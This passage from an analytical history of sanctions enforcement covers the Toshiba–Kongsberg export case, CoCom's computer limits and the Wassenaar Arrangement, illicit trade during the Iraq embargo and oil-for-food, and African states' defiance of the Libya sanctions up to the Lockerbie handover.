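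The companies' licence applications described simpler, two-axis machines for a civilian plant in Leningrad. Japanese officials approved the sale even though the model named on the form did not appear in Toshiba's sales brochures. At least some of the equipment went to a naval shipyard. Engineers from both companies travelled to the Soviet Union to install it, and in 1984 Toshiba Machine sold four more machines for making propellers, these with five axes. An investigation commissioned by Toshiba found that staff had burned records and silenced whistle-blowers, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*.

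Accounts of the discovery differ. Japanese officials said that the Moscow manager of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom after nobody would pay him to keep quiet. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from a series of clues. The case became public in the spring of 1987.

According to Wrubel, Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, and a court later convicted the company and two of its executives. The chairman and president of the parent company resigned. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for violations from three years to five and promised to double its licensing staff. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading division, charged its manager, and proposed extending the time limit for prosecutions from two years to ten. Before the reforms, six Norwegian officials had overseen export licences, compared with 488 in the US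 Commerce Department's licensing office.

The US Senate voted to ban imports of Toshiba goods for up to five years. The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions, and a government paper released by the CIA argues that helping allies improve their own controls would do more good. The government later stopped buying certain Toshiba products until the end of 1991.

It is uncertain how much the machines helped the Soviet navy. A Pentagon official estimated that they had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years and that countering this would cost $25–30 billion. But American officials contradicted one another on whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale (Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*). Toshiba claimed in its own defence that the Soviet Union already had similar French equipment, and Norwegian police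 found that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years (Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*).

According to Wrubel, the United States had previously overlooked many evasions by its allies because it feared breaking up CoCom. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* counts Toshiba–Kongsberg as the only evasion that drew a strong American policy response. Public exposure and the threat of losing American customers made Japan and Norway reform within months.

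### Computers and the performance limits

CoCom controlled computers by performance, so a fixed limit covered more and more ordinary machines as technology improved. Its members argued for ten years over where to set the limit before they compromised in July 1984. They raised the maximum "processing data rate", the speed at which a machine could handle data, by half, to 48 (*U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*). The change lifted restrictions on simple home computers such as the Commodore 64, but Apple's Macintosh and the IBM PC-AT remained restricted (*Computer Export Rules Due*).

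In May 1990 the United States proposed a limit of 275, nearly six times the 1984 figure. The following year, according to Tech Monitor, CoCom agreed to let its members sell personal computers, workstations and minicomputers to the Soviet Union. Supercomputer controls also fell behind the technology, and *Finding Common Ground* calls their fixed thresholds obsolete and recommends limits that follow the industry's progress. In 1993 the Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 million to 2,000 million theoretical operations per second. The thresholds for AI chips have needed similar revision, and a compute cap would also become outdated as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computation.

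Members also disagreed about selling the means to make computers. In 1988 a British company signed a $450 million contract to build a factory in Soviet Armenia that could make 25,000 industrial microcomputers a year. The United States suggested a lower-quality product, and Britain refused, according to a 1989 article from the American Institute of Physics.

### Whether the controls slowed Soviet computing

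The Soviet Union copied much of what it could not buy. Its Riad mainframes reproduced IBM's 360 and 370 series, and its Agat personal computer was a copy of the Apple II, according to press reports cited by Wrubel. So the controls did not keep the designs out. Copying meant starting behind the original, but Soviet industry might have lagged even with free access to Western machines.

European and Japanese officials told OTA that ending CoCom would change trade only a little. The Soviet Union had few goods to sell in return for Western imports, and its bureaucracy put companies off. One computer executive said he would have declined an offer to build a machine in Sverdlovsk even without export controls. OTA calls its interviews impressionistic, and many of the interviewees stood to gain from looser rules.

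The delay caused by a 1962 embargo on steel pipe is clearer. The United States arranged the embargo through NATO, knowing that Britain would block it in CoCom. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. The Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe opened about a year late, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe production. Computer controls may similarly have slowed the supply of good machines without preventing the Soviet Union from building its own, but the length of that delay is unknown.

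The costs to exporters are easier to document. A presidential task force found that CoCom approval added an average of 40 days to most American export cases, and customers could turn to a competitor in the meantime. Western Europe had more to lose overall, since trade with the East made up 2–6% of total trade for its larger economies in the early 1980s, but only 1.7% of American exports. The controls may have succeeded despite these costs, because even a short delay in the East's access to technology could have been worth more to Western armed forces than the lost sales.

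### Dissolution and the Wassenaar Arrangement

In 1991 CoCom halved its list of controlled civilian technology, after cutting it by a third the year before. The White House cited the changed strategic situation and the rapid spread of some technologies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Ease High-Tech Ban Against Soviets*. The Soviet Union broke up that December, removing the threat that had united CoCom's members. They dissolved CoCom on 31 March 1994 but kept many of the controls in their national laws.

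In July 1996 they and other countries established the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses. Its members agree on common lists, but each government decides what to license, so no member can veto another's exports. Russia and several of its former allies joined, so CoCom's main target now helps decide what the lists cover.

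## How illegal trade with Iraq was tolerated (1990–2003)

While CoCom was winding down, the UN Security Council imposed a nearly total trade embargo on Iraq. It adopted resolution 661 on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out early the next year, and in April 1991 resolution 687 made disarmament the embargo's new purpose. Iraq could export oil freely again once it had fully complied with UN efforts to end its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes.

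Lifting the embargo required a Council vote, so the United States or Britain could keep it in place with a veto. Weapons inspections began that April but went more slowly than expected, and by the mid-1990s there was no end in sight. The Congressional Research Service's 2007 report *Iraq* records that critics accused Washington of planning to keep the sanctions indefinitely to weaken Saddam Hussein. Iraq's neighbours had to plan for indefinite sanctions, and they had more trade to lose than the sponsors did.

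### Jordan's exception

Jordan depended on Iraq for more than 85% of its crude oil in 1990. Its foreign minister told the UN Security Council that full compliance would cost at least $1.5 billion a year, and asked for relief under Article 50 of the UN Charter. That article lets states harmed by sanctions on another country consult the Council, but doesn't entitle them to compensation. Twenty other countries asked for relief. The Council appealed to donors, but in March 1991 all twenty-one countries complained that the response fell far short of their needs. Saudi Arabia, which might have replaced the Iraqi oil, reportedly cut off its own deliveries to Jordan as relations between the two worsened.

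Jordan kept importing Iraqi oil under the embargo and told the UN about it. The fullest account of what followed is the Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), the report of a UN investigation led by former US Federal Reserve chair Paul Volcker. In January 1991 American aircraft bombed five tanker trucks on their way to Jordan, and the State Department called the trade "a clear violation" of the embargo. On 21 May the chair of the sanctions committee proposed that it "take note" of Jordan's imports until Jordan could find another supplier. Nobody objected or explained whether taking note amounted to permission. Most of the diplomats the inquiry interviewed more than a decade later thought the committee had informally condoned the trade. Some thought the committee had approved it, and a few called the trade illegal.

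Jordan had promised to set the oil against Iraq's debts, so that Iraq would receive no money. It had also promised to report its imports every month, but it reported irregularly. In December 1993 Paul Conlon, a UN official, compared its reports with the trade statistics Jordan was sending to another UN department. Jordan had told the committee it had imported $135 million of Iraqi oil in 1991 and $256 million in 1992, but the statistics showed $269 million and $426 million. Missing months explained only part of the gap. Conlon also roughly estimated that the oil had paid off the debt by April 1992, which would mean that Iraq was now earning currency from it. His memorandum reached the committee's chair and the American, British and French delegates, but the committee's records show no discussion of it. Jordan stopped reporting in 1994, sent figures again in 1997 and 1999, and then apparently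 stopped for good.

American law barred aid to countries that broke the Iraq sanctions unless the president found that the aid served the national interest. Presidents waived this ban for Jordan every year from 1991 to 2002, and the Clinton and Bush administrations also waived it for Turkey. The United States gave Jordan at least $2.4 billion between 1991 and 2003. The waivers spared allies the penalty for trading with Iraq, whereas the Byrd Amendment had let American companies trade with Rhodesia.

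There was a reasonable case for sparing Jordan, which was poor, bordered Israel and supported the peace process, but the Council could have authorised the imports openly and supervised them. Because the committee only took note of them, no UN official inspected the goods that Jordan sent to Iraq in return. The closest thing to a check was at Aqaba, Jordan's only large port, where the British firm Lloyd's Register examined cargo for Iraq from 1994 under a contract with Jordan. Food could pass without UN approval, and Jordanian customs counted alcohol and tobacco as food, so over a few months in 2000 the firm released more than four million cigarettes and 700,000 bottles of whisky to Iraq. It reported this to the sanctions committee, which did not respond. Jordan ended the contract that year and promised to hire a replacement, but apparently never did.

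### The oil-for-food programme

Iraq could import food and medicine under the embargo, but without oil sales it could not pay for enough of either. Its income per head fell from $2,304 in 1989 to $495 in 1995, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. In 1991 the Council offered to let Iraq sell $1.6 billion of oil every six months and spend the proceeds on civilian needs under UN supervision. Iraq refused, calling the offer too small and an infringement of its sovereignty.

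In April 1995 resolution 986 raised the limit to $2 billion every six months. Iraq refused this too, but its leaders feared unrest as living standards fell, and in May 1996 they accepted. The first oil left in December. The Council lifted the limit to $5.256 billion in February 1998, after the Secretary-General reported that the programme was not meeting Iraq's food and medical needs. In December 1999 resolution 1284 abolished the limit, partly to persuade Iraq to readmit the weapons inspectors, who had been absent for a year.

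Iraq sometimes sold less oil than the limit allowed. In the six months after the 1998 increase took effect, oil averaged under $10 a barrel and Iraq earned about $3 billion. In the second half of 2000, when there was no limit and oil was above $25 a barrel, it earned $9.6 billion. The programme brought in $64.2 billion in total.

With each of these steps the Council let Iraq sell more oil, although Iraq had not met the condition in resolution 687. The Council kept control of the money. Buyers paid into an escrow account held under UN supervision at a New York branch of Banque Nationale de Paris. Between 25% and 30% of the money went to victims of the invasion of Kuwait, 13% was for the Kurdish north, and more than half paid for supplies for the rest of the country. The bank paid suppliers from the account, and UN inspectors had to confirm that the goods had arrived. Iraq's government never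 held the money, but it chose its customers and suppliers.

Any member of the sanctions committee could also put a "hold" on a supply contract. The United States often did this with dual-use goods (civilian items with possible military uses), and by May 2002 it was holding up almost $5 billion of them. UN administrators complained that Iraq could not store or distribute food and medicine properly without the trucks, forklifts and electrical equipment on hold. The United States replied that 90% of contracts went through. It also pointed out that there were no weapons inspectors in Iraq between December 1998 and November 2002 to check how the goods were used. UN staff with no training in weapons did the checking instead.

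About fifty inspectors from the Swiss firm Cotecna checked incoming goods at four border crossings, but only goods Iraq had bought through the programme. At Zakho, on the road to Turkey, the UN told them not to involve themselves with other cargo, even if it broke the sanctions. Saybolt, the Dutch company that measured the oil exports, likewise had no instructions to look for oil leaving by other routes. Thousands of trucks carried illegal goods past inspectors the UN was paying, much as Rhodesia's oil had arrived by rail while Britain kept frigates off Beira.

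### Turkey, Syria and the charge of double standards

Turkey had traded more than $2 billion a year with Iraq before the embargo. Under the embargo, Turkish trucks brought Iraqi diesel home in spare fuel tanks, through territory held by Kurdish parties that collected fees on the traffic. By 1998 about 850 trucks a day were reportedly entering Iraq, and a White House spokesman that year called the smuggling "inevitable". Turkey had asked the sanctions committee for permission in August 1996, claiming $27.3 billion in losses. The committee postponed the request for years and eventually took it off the agenda.

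In 1999 Britain and the Netherlands proposed to legalise Turkey's trade with Iraq and put the proceeds in a separate escrow account. The Kurdish parties objected that they would lose their income, and Turkey was also reluctant. Russia thought the plan would give northern Iraq the money to break away. Britain and the Netherlands dropped the plan, and in January 2000 Turkey signed a formal trade protocol with Iraq.

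Syria had been hostile to Iraq for two decades and had joined the coalition against it in 1990. In May 2000 it signed its own protocol with Iraq, and that November Iraq began pumping oil to Syria through a pipeline that had been shut since 1982. By March 2002 the pipeline was carrying between 180,000 and 250,000 barrels a day. Syria used this oil at home and exported its own at the world price. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq charged both Syria and Turkey about $6 a barrel less than the UN price. At 200,000 barrels a day, that discount was worth about $438 million a year to Syria. The Congressional Research Service puts Syria's price at about half the world level, which would make the gain larger. A neighbour that enforced the embargo gave up this discount as well as its exports to Iraq.

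Britain asked the sanctions committee to write to Syria to ask whether the pipeline was open. The committee argued about the letter in December 2000 and again the following year, but never sent it. The Russian delegate objected that "a question was halfway to an accusation". France and Russia said they would support only an inquiry into all of Iraq's neighbours, and Russia called a letter to Syria alone hypocritical. Both countries had reasons to be lenient, since their companies had oil deals waiting for the end of sanctions. But the charge of hypocrisy was accurate, because the United States had been excusing Jordan for ten years. In 2002 Syria joined the Council and could block the letter itself. By then the United States was not pressing very hard, and many experts thought it wanted Syrian help against terrorism.

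The committee worked by consensus, so it needed every member's consent to approve a contract under the programme or an inquiry into smuggling. This made the programme strict and the rest of the embargo lax, because one suspicious government could stop a contract and one friendly government could stop an inquiry.

The largest single series of illegal sales came in the weeks before the 2003 invasion. A company backed by Jordan's government loaded 7.7 million barrels of oil at Khor al-Amaya, a Gulf terminal that the UN had not authorised. It paid Iraq about $54 million, or $7 a barrel for oil worth about $26. Selling the oil through the programme could have put $200 million into the escrow account. The Independent Inquiry Committee found that the US government had approved the sales. The government declined to discuss them except to say that its actions were consistent with its general policy.

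### Where the illicit money came from

The inquiry estimated Iraq's illicit income between 1990 and 2003 as follows, in millions of dollars.

| Source | Before oil-for-food | During oil-for-food |
|---|---|---|
| Trade with Jordan | 2,600 | 3,377 |
| Trade with Syria | – | 3,132 |
| Trade with Turkey | – | 807 |
| Trade with Egypt | – | 45 |
| Private sales | – | 1,030 |
| Surcharges on programme oil | – | 229 |
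| Kickbacks on programme supplies | – | 1,583 |
| Total | 2,600 | 10,203 |

Of the $12.8 billion total, $10.99 billion (about 86%) came from trade outside the programme and $1.81 billion from surcharges and kickbacks inside it. The real total may be higher, because the figure for Turkey leaves out the diesel trade before 2000. The Iraq Survey Group's report, often called the Duelfer report, gives a lower total of $10.9 billion. The group lacked complete Iraqi records for Jordan and estimated $4.4 billion rather than $6 billion, which accounts for most of the difference.

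Iraq began demanding surcharges of 25 to 30 cents a barrel in 2000, and 139 of the 248 companies that bought its oil paid them. The companies could afford the surcharges because the UN set the oil's price before each sale, often low enough to leave traders a margin. In September 2001 the Council's members agreed to set the price after the sale. This reduced the margin, but sales also fell by about a quarter and took a year to recover, which left less money for food and medicine.

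Kickbacks brought in seven times as much as surcharges. Iraq usually demanded 10% of a contract's value, and suppliers recovered the money by overcharging or delivering poor goods. Of the 3,614 companies that sold to Iraq, 2,253 took part. UN staff flagged some overpriced contracts to the sanctions committee, but its members almost never held one up over price. The British and American officials who examined contracts were mostly looking for weapons components, and some other delegations did not screen contracts at all. In September 2003 American auditors looked at 759 contracts and found signs of overpricing in at least 48% of them.

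The scandal that broke in 2004 was mainly about the Oil-for-Food Programme. Investigators found that its director, Benon Sevan, had solicited oil allocations for a trading company, and newspapers printed lists of politicians who had allegedly received allocations. Trade with Jordan, Turkey and Syria had earned Iraq about five times as much as its illicit income from the programme, and governments had known about this trade for years.

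The UN still controlled most of Iraq's oil money. During the programme Iraq earned about $73 billion from oil, legally and illegally, and about $10 billion of this, or 14%, reached its government outside UN supervision.

### Child mortality and support for the embargo

In 1999 the UN children's agency, UNICEF, published its first national survey of child deaths in Iraq since 1991. In the government-controlled centre and south, deaths before the age of five had risen from 56 per thousand births in 1984–1989 to 131 in 1994–1999. UNICEF calculated that about 500,000 more young children had died than would have died if the earlier trend had continued. In the Kurdish north, where the embargo was the same but the UN distributed the supplies, the rate had fallen from 80 to 72.

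Opponents of the embargo cited the estimate of 500,000 deaths for years. UNICEF had taken precautions against tampering and was confident in the results, but in 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli argued in *BMJ Global Health* that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the 1999 figures. They relied on several surveys conducted after his fall, which found no large and lasting rise in child deaths during the 1990s. The original estimate is hard to defend because these surveys agree with one another and his officials had no part in them.

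The embargo caused serious hardship even if the estimate was wrong. Incomes collapsed, and about 32% of Iraqi children were chronically malnourished in 1996. That share fell to just over 20% by 1999 as the programme's food arrived. The United States and Britain blamed the remaining hardship on Iraq's government, which they accused of neglecting its people, while UN administrators blamed both that government and the American and British holds.

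The belief that sanctions were killing children on a large scale weakened enforcement, whether or not it was true. According to the Congressional Research Service, sympathy for Iraqis led governments in the region to relax the embargo or defy it openly. Saddam Hussein understood this, and the Iraq Survey Group judged that he wanted the world to see his people as hostages of the UN.

### The smart sanctions plan

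When George W. Bush took office in January 2001, his officials thought enforcement was collapsing. His secretary of state, Colin Powell, proposed a deal that became known as "smart sanctions". The Security Council would let most civilian goods into Iraq without case-by-case approval, and in return the neighbours' illegal trade would come under UN control. Powell hoped this would address the humanitarian complaint and cut off Saddam Hussein's private income.

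Britain put the plan into a draft resolution in May. Each neighbour could import up to 150,000 barrels of Iraqi oil a day through monitored crossings, at a price it negotiated with Iraq. It would pay in goods or into a national escrow account, which Iraq could spend only on purchases from that country. Jordan, Syria and Turkey would have kept most of their cheap oil and their export market, but could no longer have traded without inspection.

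Iraq threatened Turkey with "severe consequences" if it cooperated, and put similar pressure on Jordan and Syria. President Bashar al-Assad of Syria told the Secretary-General that checkpoints would violate his country's sovereignty and that sanctions on such terms would not be implemented. Jordan's prime minister called the plan a threat to national security. In June, Jordan and Turkey spoke against it in the Council, and Russia, France and China said they could not support border controls that the neighbours opposed. Britain withdrew the draft before a vote.

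The United States had little left to threaten Iraq's neighbours with. It had waived its penalties against Jordan for a decade, so a government deciding whether to accept inspectors had no reason to expect punishment for refusing. But Iraq could stop selling them cheap oil at any time.

Relations between the United States and Russia improved after the attacks of September 2001, and in May 2002 the Council passed the uncontroversial half of the plan. Resolution 1409 created a Goods Review List of dual-use items. UN weapons inspectors checked each contract against the list, and the sanctions committee reviewed only the items on it. The resolution relaxed the supervision of legal trade but added no border controls to curb illegal trade, because Iraq's neighbours maintained that these would damage their economies.

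Enforcement improved only at sea. A multinational naval force patrolled the Gulf, where smugglers stayed close to the Iranian coast and paid Iran's Revolutionary Guard about a quarter of the proceeds for protection. Smuggling on this route had fallen by 2002. The inquiry credits the patrols and growing Iranian cooperation, but Iraq also needed the route less once it could pump oil to Syria and pay fewer middlemen.

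### The weapons Iraq did not rebuild

After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found some chemical shells from before 1991, but no rebuilt stockpiles of banned weapons and no active nuclear weapons programme. So the weapons ban, which mattered most to the sanctions' sponsors, had held, even though Iraq had illegally exported billions of dollars of oil.

In 2004 the political scientists George Lopez and David Cortright argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the sanctions had worked. In their view, the sanctions had pushed Iraq into accepting inspections and kept most of its oil money out of the government's hands, and the screening of imports had denied Iraq essential parts. The figures on illicit income support the claim about oil money. Iraq was also limited in how it could use its illicit income, since it had to spend most of its earnings from Jordan, and 60–70% of those from Syria and Turkey,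 on goods from or through those countries.

Iraq still obtained military equipment through the illegal trade. Syria was more willing than any other neighbour to let arms cross its territory. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq used its illicit income to slow the decline of its conventional forces. It also judged that the trade protocols helped Iraq obtain some dual-use goods that could have served a weapons programme. The budget of the Military Industrialization Commission, which handled much of the illicit buying, grew from $7.8 million in 1996 to $500 million in 2003. The embargo contained Iraq in 1996, but it might not have done so in 2010 had it lasted that long.

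The effects of the embargo are also hard to separate from those of the inspections. UN inspectors destroyed weapons and equipment in Iraq until 1998, and Saddam Hussein may have put off rebuilding them because he expected the sanctions to end. But he had more reason to admit inspectors and delay rebuilding while his oil revenue was in a UN account.

In 2002 the Bush administration drew the opposite conclusion from the same leakage, saying that the sanctions were eroding and deciding that it had to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The illegal trade was easy to see in the trucks at the Turkish border, but inspectors had been out of Iraq for nearly four years and could not report that it had no weapons of mass destruction.

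## How African states stopped observing the Libya sanctions (1992–2003)

In June 1998 the Organization of African Unity (OAU), the forerunner of the African Union, declared that it would no longer obey the Security Council's sanctions on Libya. Most of the illegal trade with Iraq went on without any government making such a declaration.

The sanctions followed two bombings. On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish village of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. Nine months later a second bomb destroyed a French airliner, UTA flight 772, over Niger and killed 171. In 1991 Britain and the United States charged two Libyans with the Lockerbie bombing and demanded that Libya surrender them, disclose what it knew and pay compensation. France, which suspected other Libyans of the UTA bombing, demanded Libya's help with its investigation.

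### What the two resolutions banned

The Security Council's resolution 748 (1992) banned all flights to and from Libya unless the sanctions committee approved them on humanitarian grounds. It also banned the supply of arms, aircraft and aircraft parts to Libya, and the maintenance and new insurance of Libyan aircraft. It told states to reduce the staff at Libyan embassies. Ten Council members voted for the resolution, and Cape Verde, China, India, Morocco and Zimbabwe abstained.

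Security Council resolution 883 (1993) froze Libyan government funds abroad, tightened the air embargo and banned some equipment for oil terminals and refineries. The freeze exempted money from new sales of oil or farm products if buyers paid it into separate accounts. *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Libya* (1993), an article in the energy newsletter MEES, found that the sanctions did not directly obstruct oil exports, but that the equipment ban might eventually hamper them. In 1998 the American ambassador to the UN, Bill Richardson, pointed out that Libya could still sell its oil on the open market and was the richest country in Africa per head.

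The countries that bought Libyan oil therefore lost little trade by complying. The air embargo put more of the burden on Libya's neighbours. Malta complained that it hurt travel and investment, and the OAU cited losses to other African peoples.

Under resolution 748, the sanctions would last until the Security Council decided that Libya had met the demands of Britain, France and the United States and had renounced terrorism "by concrete actions". The Council reviewed the sanctions every 120 days, but they had no end date, so any of the three governments could veto their removal.

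### Early flights and reprimands

In April 1996 Libya tested the air embargo by flying one of its own aircraft from Tripoli to Jeddah, the Saudi airport nearest Mecca. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Says Flight of Libyan Aircraft to Jeddah Clear Violation* (1996), the Security Council called the flight "totally unacceptable" because the Council had already arranged a legal way for Libyan pilgrims to travel.

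The committee's *Letter Dated 31 December 1997 from the Chairman* (Wlosowicz, 1997) describes three more incidents. In January 1997 Libya announced that its airline would resume international flights, and a Libyan aircraft reportedly flew to Accra. The committee asked Ghana and Libya for information. In March another Libyan aircraft flew to Jeddah, and the committee reminded all UN members of their obligations. In May Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, flew to Niger and Nigeria. The committee met twice and ruled that he had breached the sanctions.

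None of these responses carried a penalty. In the earlier inequality, the chance of detection (q) was close to one, since a president's aircraft is hard to hide, but the only consequence of detection (F) was embarrassment. Embarrassment still mattered in 1997. The Mail & Guardian's *Libya violates sanctions* (1997) reports that Niger and Nigeria denied knowingly violating the sanctions, which suggests that they did not want to be seen as defying the Council.

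The legal exemptions also worked fairly well. In 1997 the committee approved 70 medical evacuations and 45 return flights by EgyptAir for pilgrims. It required that no Libyan company own the aircraft or profit from the flights.

### The OAU decision of June 1998

Libya had sued Britain and the United States at the International Court of Justice in March 1992. It argued that the Montreal Convention of 1971, a treaty on attacks against civil aviation, entitled it to try the suspects itself. On 27 February 1998 the Court ruled that it had jurisdiction and that Libya's claims were admissible, but it had not yet considered whether Libya was right.

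The Council debated the ruling for a day in March. According to the United Nations (1998) record of the morning session, the Arab League proposed three alternatives to a trial in Britain or the United States: a trial in a neutral country chosen by the Council, a trial by Scottish judges at The Hague, or a special UN tribunal there. Richardson called the Court's ruling procedural and said that Libya still had to surrender the suspects. Slovenia's ambassador recalled that the Court had refused Libya's request for interim protection in 1992. In the afternoon, according to another United Nations (1998) record, Ghana's representative argued that the ruling appeared to weaken the foundations of the sanctions, and Zimbabwe's called it a firm basis for removing them.

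African leaders went further at their summit in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, on 8–10 June. In *The Crisis Between the Great Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (1998), the Organization of African Unity (OAU) said its members would immediately ignore the sanctions where they affected religious obligations, humanitarian emergencies or official OAU business. From September, members would stop complying with both resolutions altogether unless Britain and the United States accepted a trial in a neutral country by the July review.

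Besides citing the losses to Libya and other African countries, the OAU claimed that the resolutions violated three provisions of the UN Charter. Article 33 tells the parties to a dispute to seek a peaceful settlement first, and Article 36(3) says that legal disputes should generally go to the International Court of Justice. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Council votes. If Britain and the United States had abstained, resolution 748 would have had eight votes, one short of the nine it needed. But the duty to abstain covers decisions on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, and the Council had adopted the sanctions under Chapter VII, which weakens this last argument.

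The OAU also stretched the Court's ruling. It demanded a trial in a neutral country "pursuant to the verdict" of the Court, but the judges had not decided where the trial should take place. Nor had they questioned the sanctions, although the OAU wanted the Council to suspend them until the Court gave its final judgment. A ruling on jurisdiction was still useful to governments that wanted to stop complying, because it let them present their refusal as respect for international law. (States later argued about legal validity in the case of Iran too.)

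Collective refusal of this kind erodes third states' compliance differently from smuggling. A smuggler's profit shrinks as others join in, as in the Cournot example, but each state that joined the refusal made it easier for the rest, because the Council could embarrass Ghana or Niger individually but not a whole continent acting on a joint decision. The African states also attached a condition and a date to their refusal, so the sponsors knew what would prevent it. According to Inter Press Service, the Arab League's 22 members agreed in Cairo to a narrower version, covering regional travel by Libya's leaders, humanitarian flights and pilgrimages.

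### The Netherlands offer and the handover

President Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso, who had hosted the summit, flew to Tripoli on 20 July, reportedly without permission. By the end of the month three African leaders had defied the embargo, according to MEES's *Libya Urges Arabs To Defy Embargo* (1998). President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt still asked the committee for permission before visiting Gaddafi, who had just had a hip operation. The committee gave him the first exemption of its kind, the Associated Press reported.

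On 24 August Britain and the United States offered to let a Scottish court try the two men in the Netherlands, under Scots law but with three judges instead of a jury. Three days later the Council unanimously endorsed the plan in resolution 1192. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Welcomes Joint United Kingdom/United States Initiative* (1998), Libya had asked for more time to study the documents. Its ambassador told the Council that Libya accepted a Scottish court in the Netherlands but still had legal questions.

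Resolution 1192 also changed how the sanctions could end. In 1993 the Council had said only that it was ready to review them with a view to suspension if Libya produced the suspects and satisfied the French investigators. Now it decided to suspend them as soon as the Secretary-General reported that Libya had done so. This required no further vote, so nobody could veto it. Brazil's ambassador welcomed the change, having argued for years that a target should know exactly which acts would end the sanctions on it.

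African flights to Libya increased after the offer, and the Mail & Guardian's *Mugabe defies Libya ban* (1998) reports a sharp rise in violations from September. President Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe flew in on 21 November, and Libyan television linked his visit to the OAU decision. The sponsors had missed the OAU's July deadline, but by the time of these flights they had accepted the kind of trial the OAU demanded. Some of the visitors also had other reasons to come. Laurent Kabila of the Democratic Republic of Congo and Yoweri Museveni of Uganda, who were on opposite sides of the war in Congo, both flew to Libya in the last week of December. Gaddafi had offered to help settle that war, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Museveni Flies to Libya* (1998).

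The UN Security Council expressed concern about the violations. At its October 1998 review it kept the sanctions in force and noted the committee's efforts to make pilgrimage flights easier (UN Security Council, 1998). By February 1999 the committee was offering to approve a whole season's flights in advance (United Nations, *Libya Committee*, 1999), but it kept its old conditions on who could own the aircraft. The offer addressed some of the restrictions the OAU had refused to observe from June 1998, so the rules were moving towards what African governments had said they would do anyway.

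Libya feared that the trial would become a pretext for more pressure. Nelson Mandela, then president of South Africa, and the Saudi government mediated. Inter Press Service reported that after meeting Mandela, Gaddafi said he had received assurances that the Council would suspend the sanctions when the suspects arrived and lift them soon afterwards. On 19 March Libya promised to make the men available by 6 April, and the Council's president, Qin (1999), confirmed this in *Statement made to the press on 23 March 1999*. The suspects landed in the Netherlands on 5 April aboard a UN aircraft, according to the Secretary-General's letter to the Council (United Nations, 1999), and the suspension took effect that afternoon.

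### Whether erosion or sanctions produced the settlement

A blog post on the case, *UN Lockerbie sanctions against Libya crumble* (2015), argues that the OAU decision and similar ones by other organisations "induced" Britain and the United States to accept a neutral venue, which they had rejected for years. The timing fits this account, since the offer came 75 days after the summit and a week before the wider African refusal to observe the sanctions was due to begin. Britain's ambassador told the Council that his government would still have preferred a trial in Scotland, but had acted on the OAU and Arab League proposal, conscious of the international desire to end the stalemate.

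Both sides agreed that Libya had been willing for years to accept a Scottish court in a third country, so Libya's position cannot explain why the offer came in August 1998. But the African threat was only one of the new pressures that year. The Court's ruling meant that Britain and the United States might eventually lose the case on its merits, and some of the victims' families also supported a neutral venue. By 24 August the sponsors had persuaded the Dutch government and drafted a detailed agreement, so they probably began work well before then, perhaps before the summit. The preamble of resolution 1192 mentions letters from the OAU and other organisations from 1994 to 1997, but not the June decision, even though Libya had sent it to the Council (Dorda (1998), in *Letter Dated 10 June 1998 from the Permanent Representative*).

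The other reading is that the sanctions had already brought Libya to bargain. In 1992 it claimed the right to try the men itself. According to its ambassador, the proposals for a trial abroad were more than four years old by August 1998, so they date from 1994 or earlier. Accepting a trial abroad was Libya's main concession on Lockerbie, and it came before the flights of 1996 and 1997 and well before the OAU decision, so the erosion of the sanctions cannot have caused it. From 1996 Libya also cooperated with the French magistrate investigating the UTA bombing.

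It is harder to show that the sanctions hurt Libya. Libya claimed enormous damage, including almost $1.3 billion in health and social welfare, in a document circulated by the United Nations (1998). But it was using these figures to argue for an end to the sanctions, and Richardson quoted a report co-written by Libya's government that found a steady fall in child mortality. Gaddafi's insistence on assurances that the sanctions would end is better evidence that they hurt.

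The chronology supports parts of both readings. Libya first accepted a trial by Scottish judges, and the sponsors later gave way on where it would be held. The threat of mass refusal probably hastened the sponsors' concession, but the sharp rise in flights came after the offer, so it cannot have caused it. Those flights may have let Libya hold out for better assurances during the seven months before the handover. But flights carrying visiting presidents did not bring back European airlines, supply aircraft parts or unfreeze Libya's bank accounts.

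### Four years of suspension

The Security Council did not lift the suspended sanctions as quickly as Gaddafi expected. The Secretary-General had 90 days to report on Libya's remaining obligations, including its renunciation of terrorism, according to the United Nations' *Measures Against Libya Suspended on 5 April, Security Council Notes* (1999). In July 1999 the Council welcomed Libya's progress but left the sanctions suspended. The United States argued that nobody could judge Libya's cooperation until after the trial, while several non-aligned members wanted the sanctions lifted at once (Global Policy Forum). African leaders also demanded this in the Organization of African Unity's *Decision on the Crisis between the Libyan Arab Jamahiriya*, which praised those who had worked to carry out the Ouagadougou decision.

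The Scottish court convicted one of the two men. In August 2003 Libya accepted responsibility for the Lockerbie bombing and agreed to pay each victim's family up to $10 million, or as much as $2.7 billion in total. Each family would receive $4 million once the Council lifted the UN sanctions, and more if the United States eased its own sanctions and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

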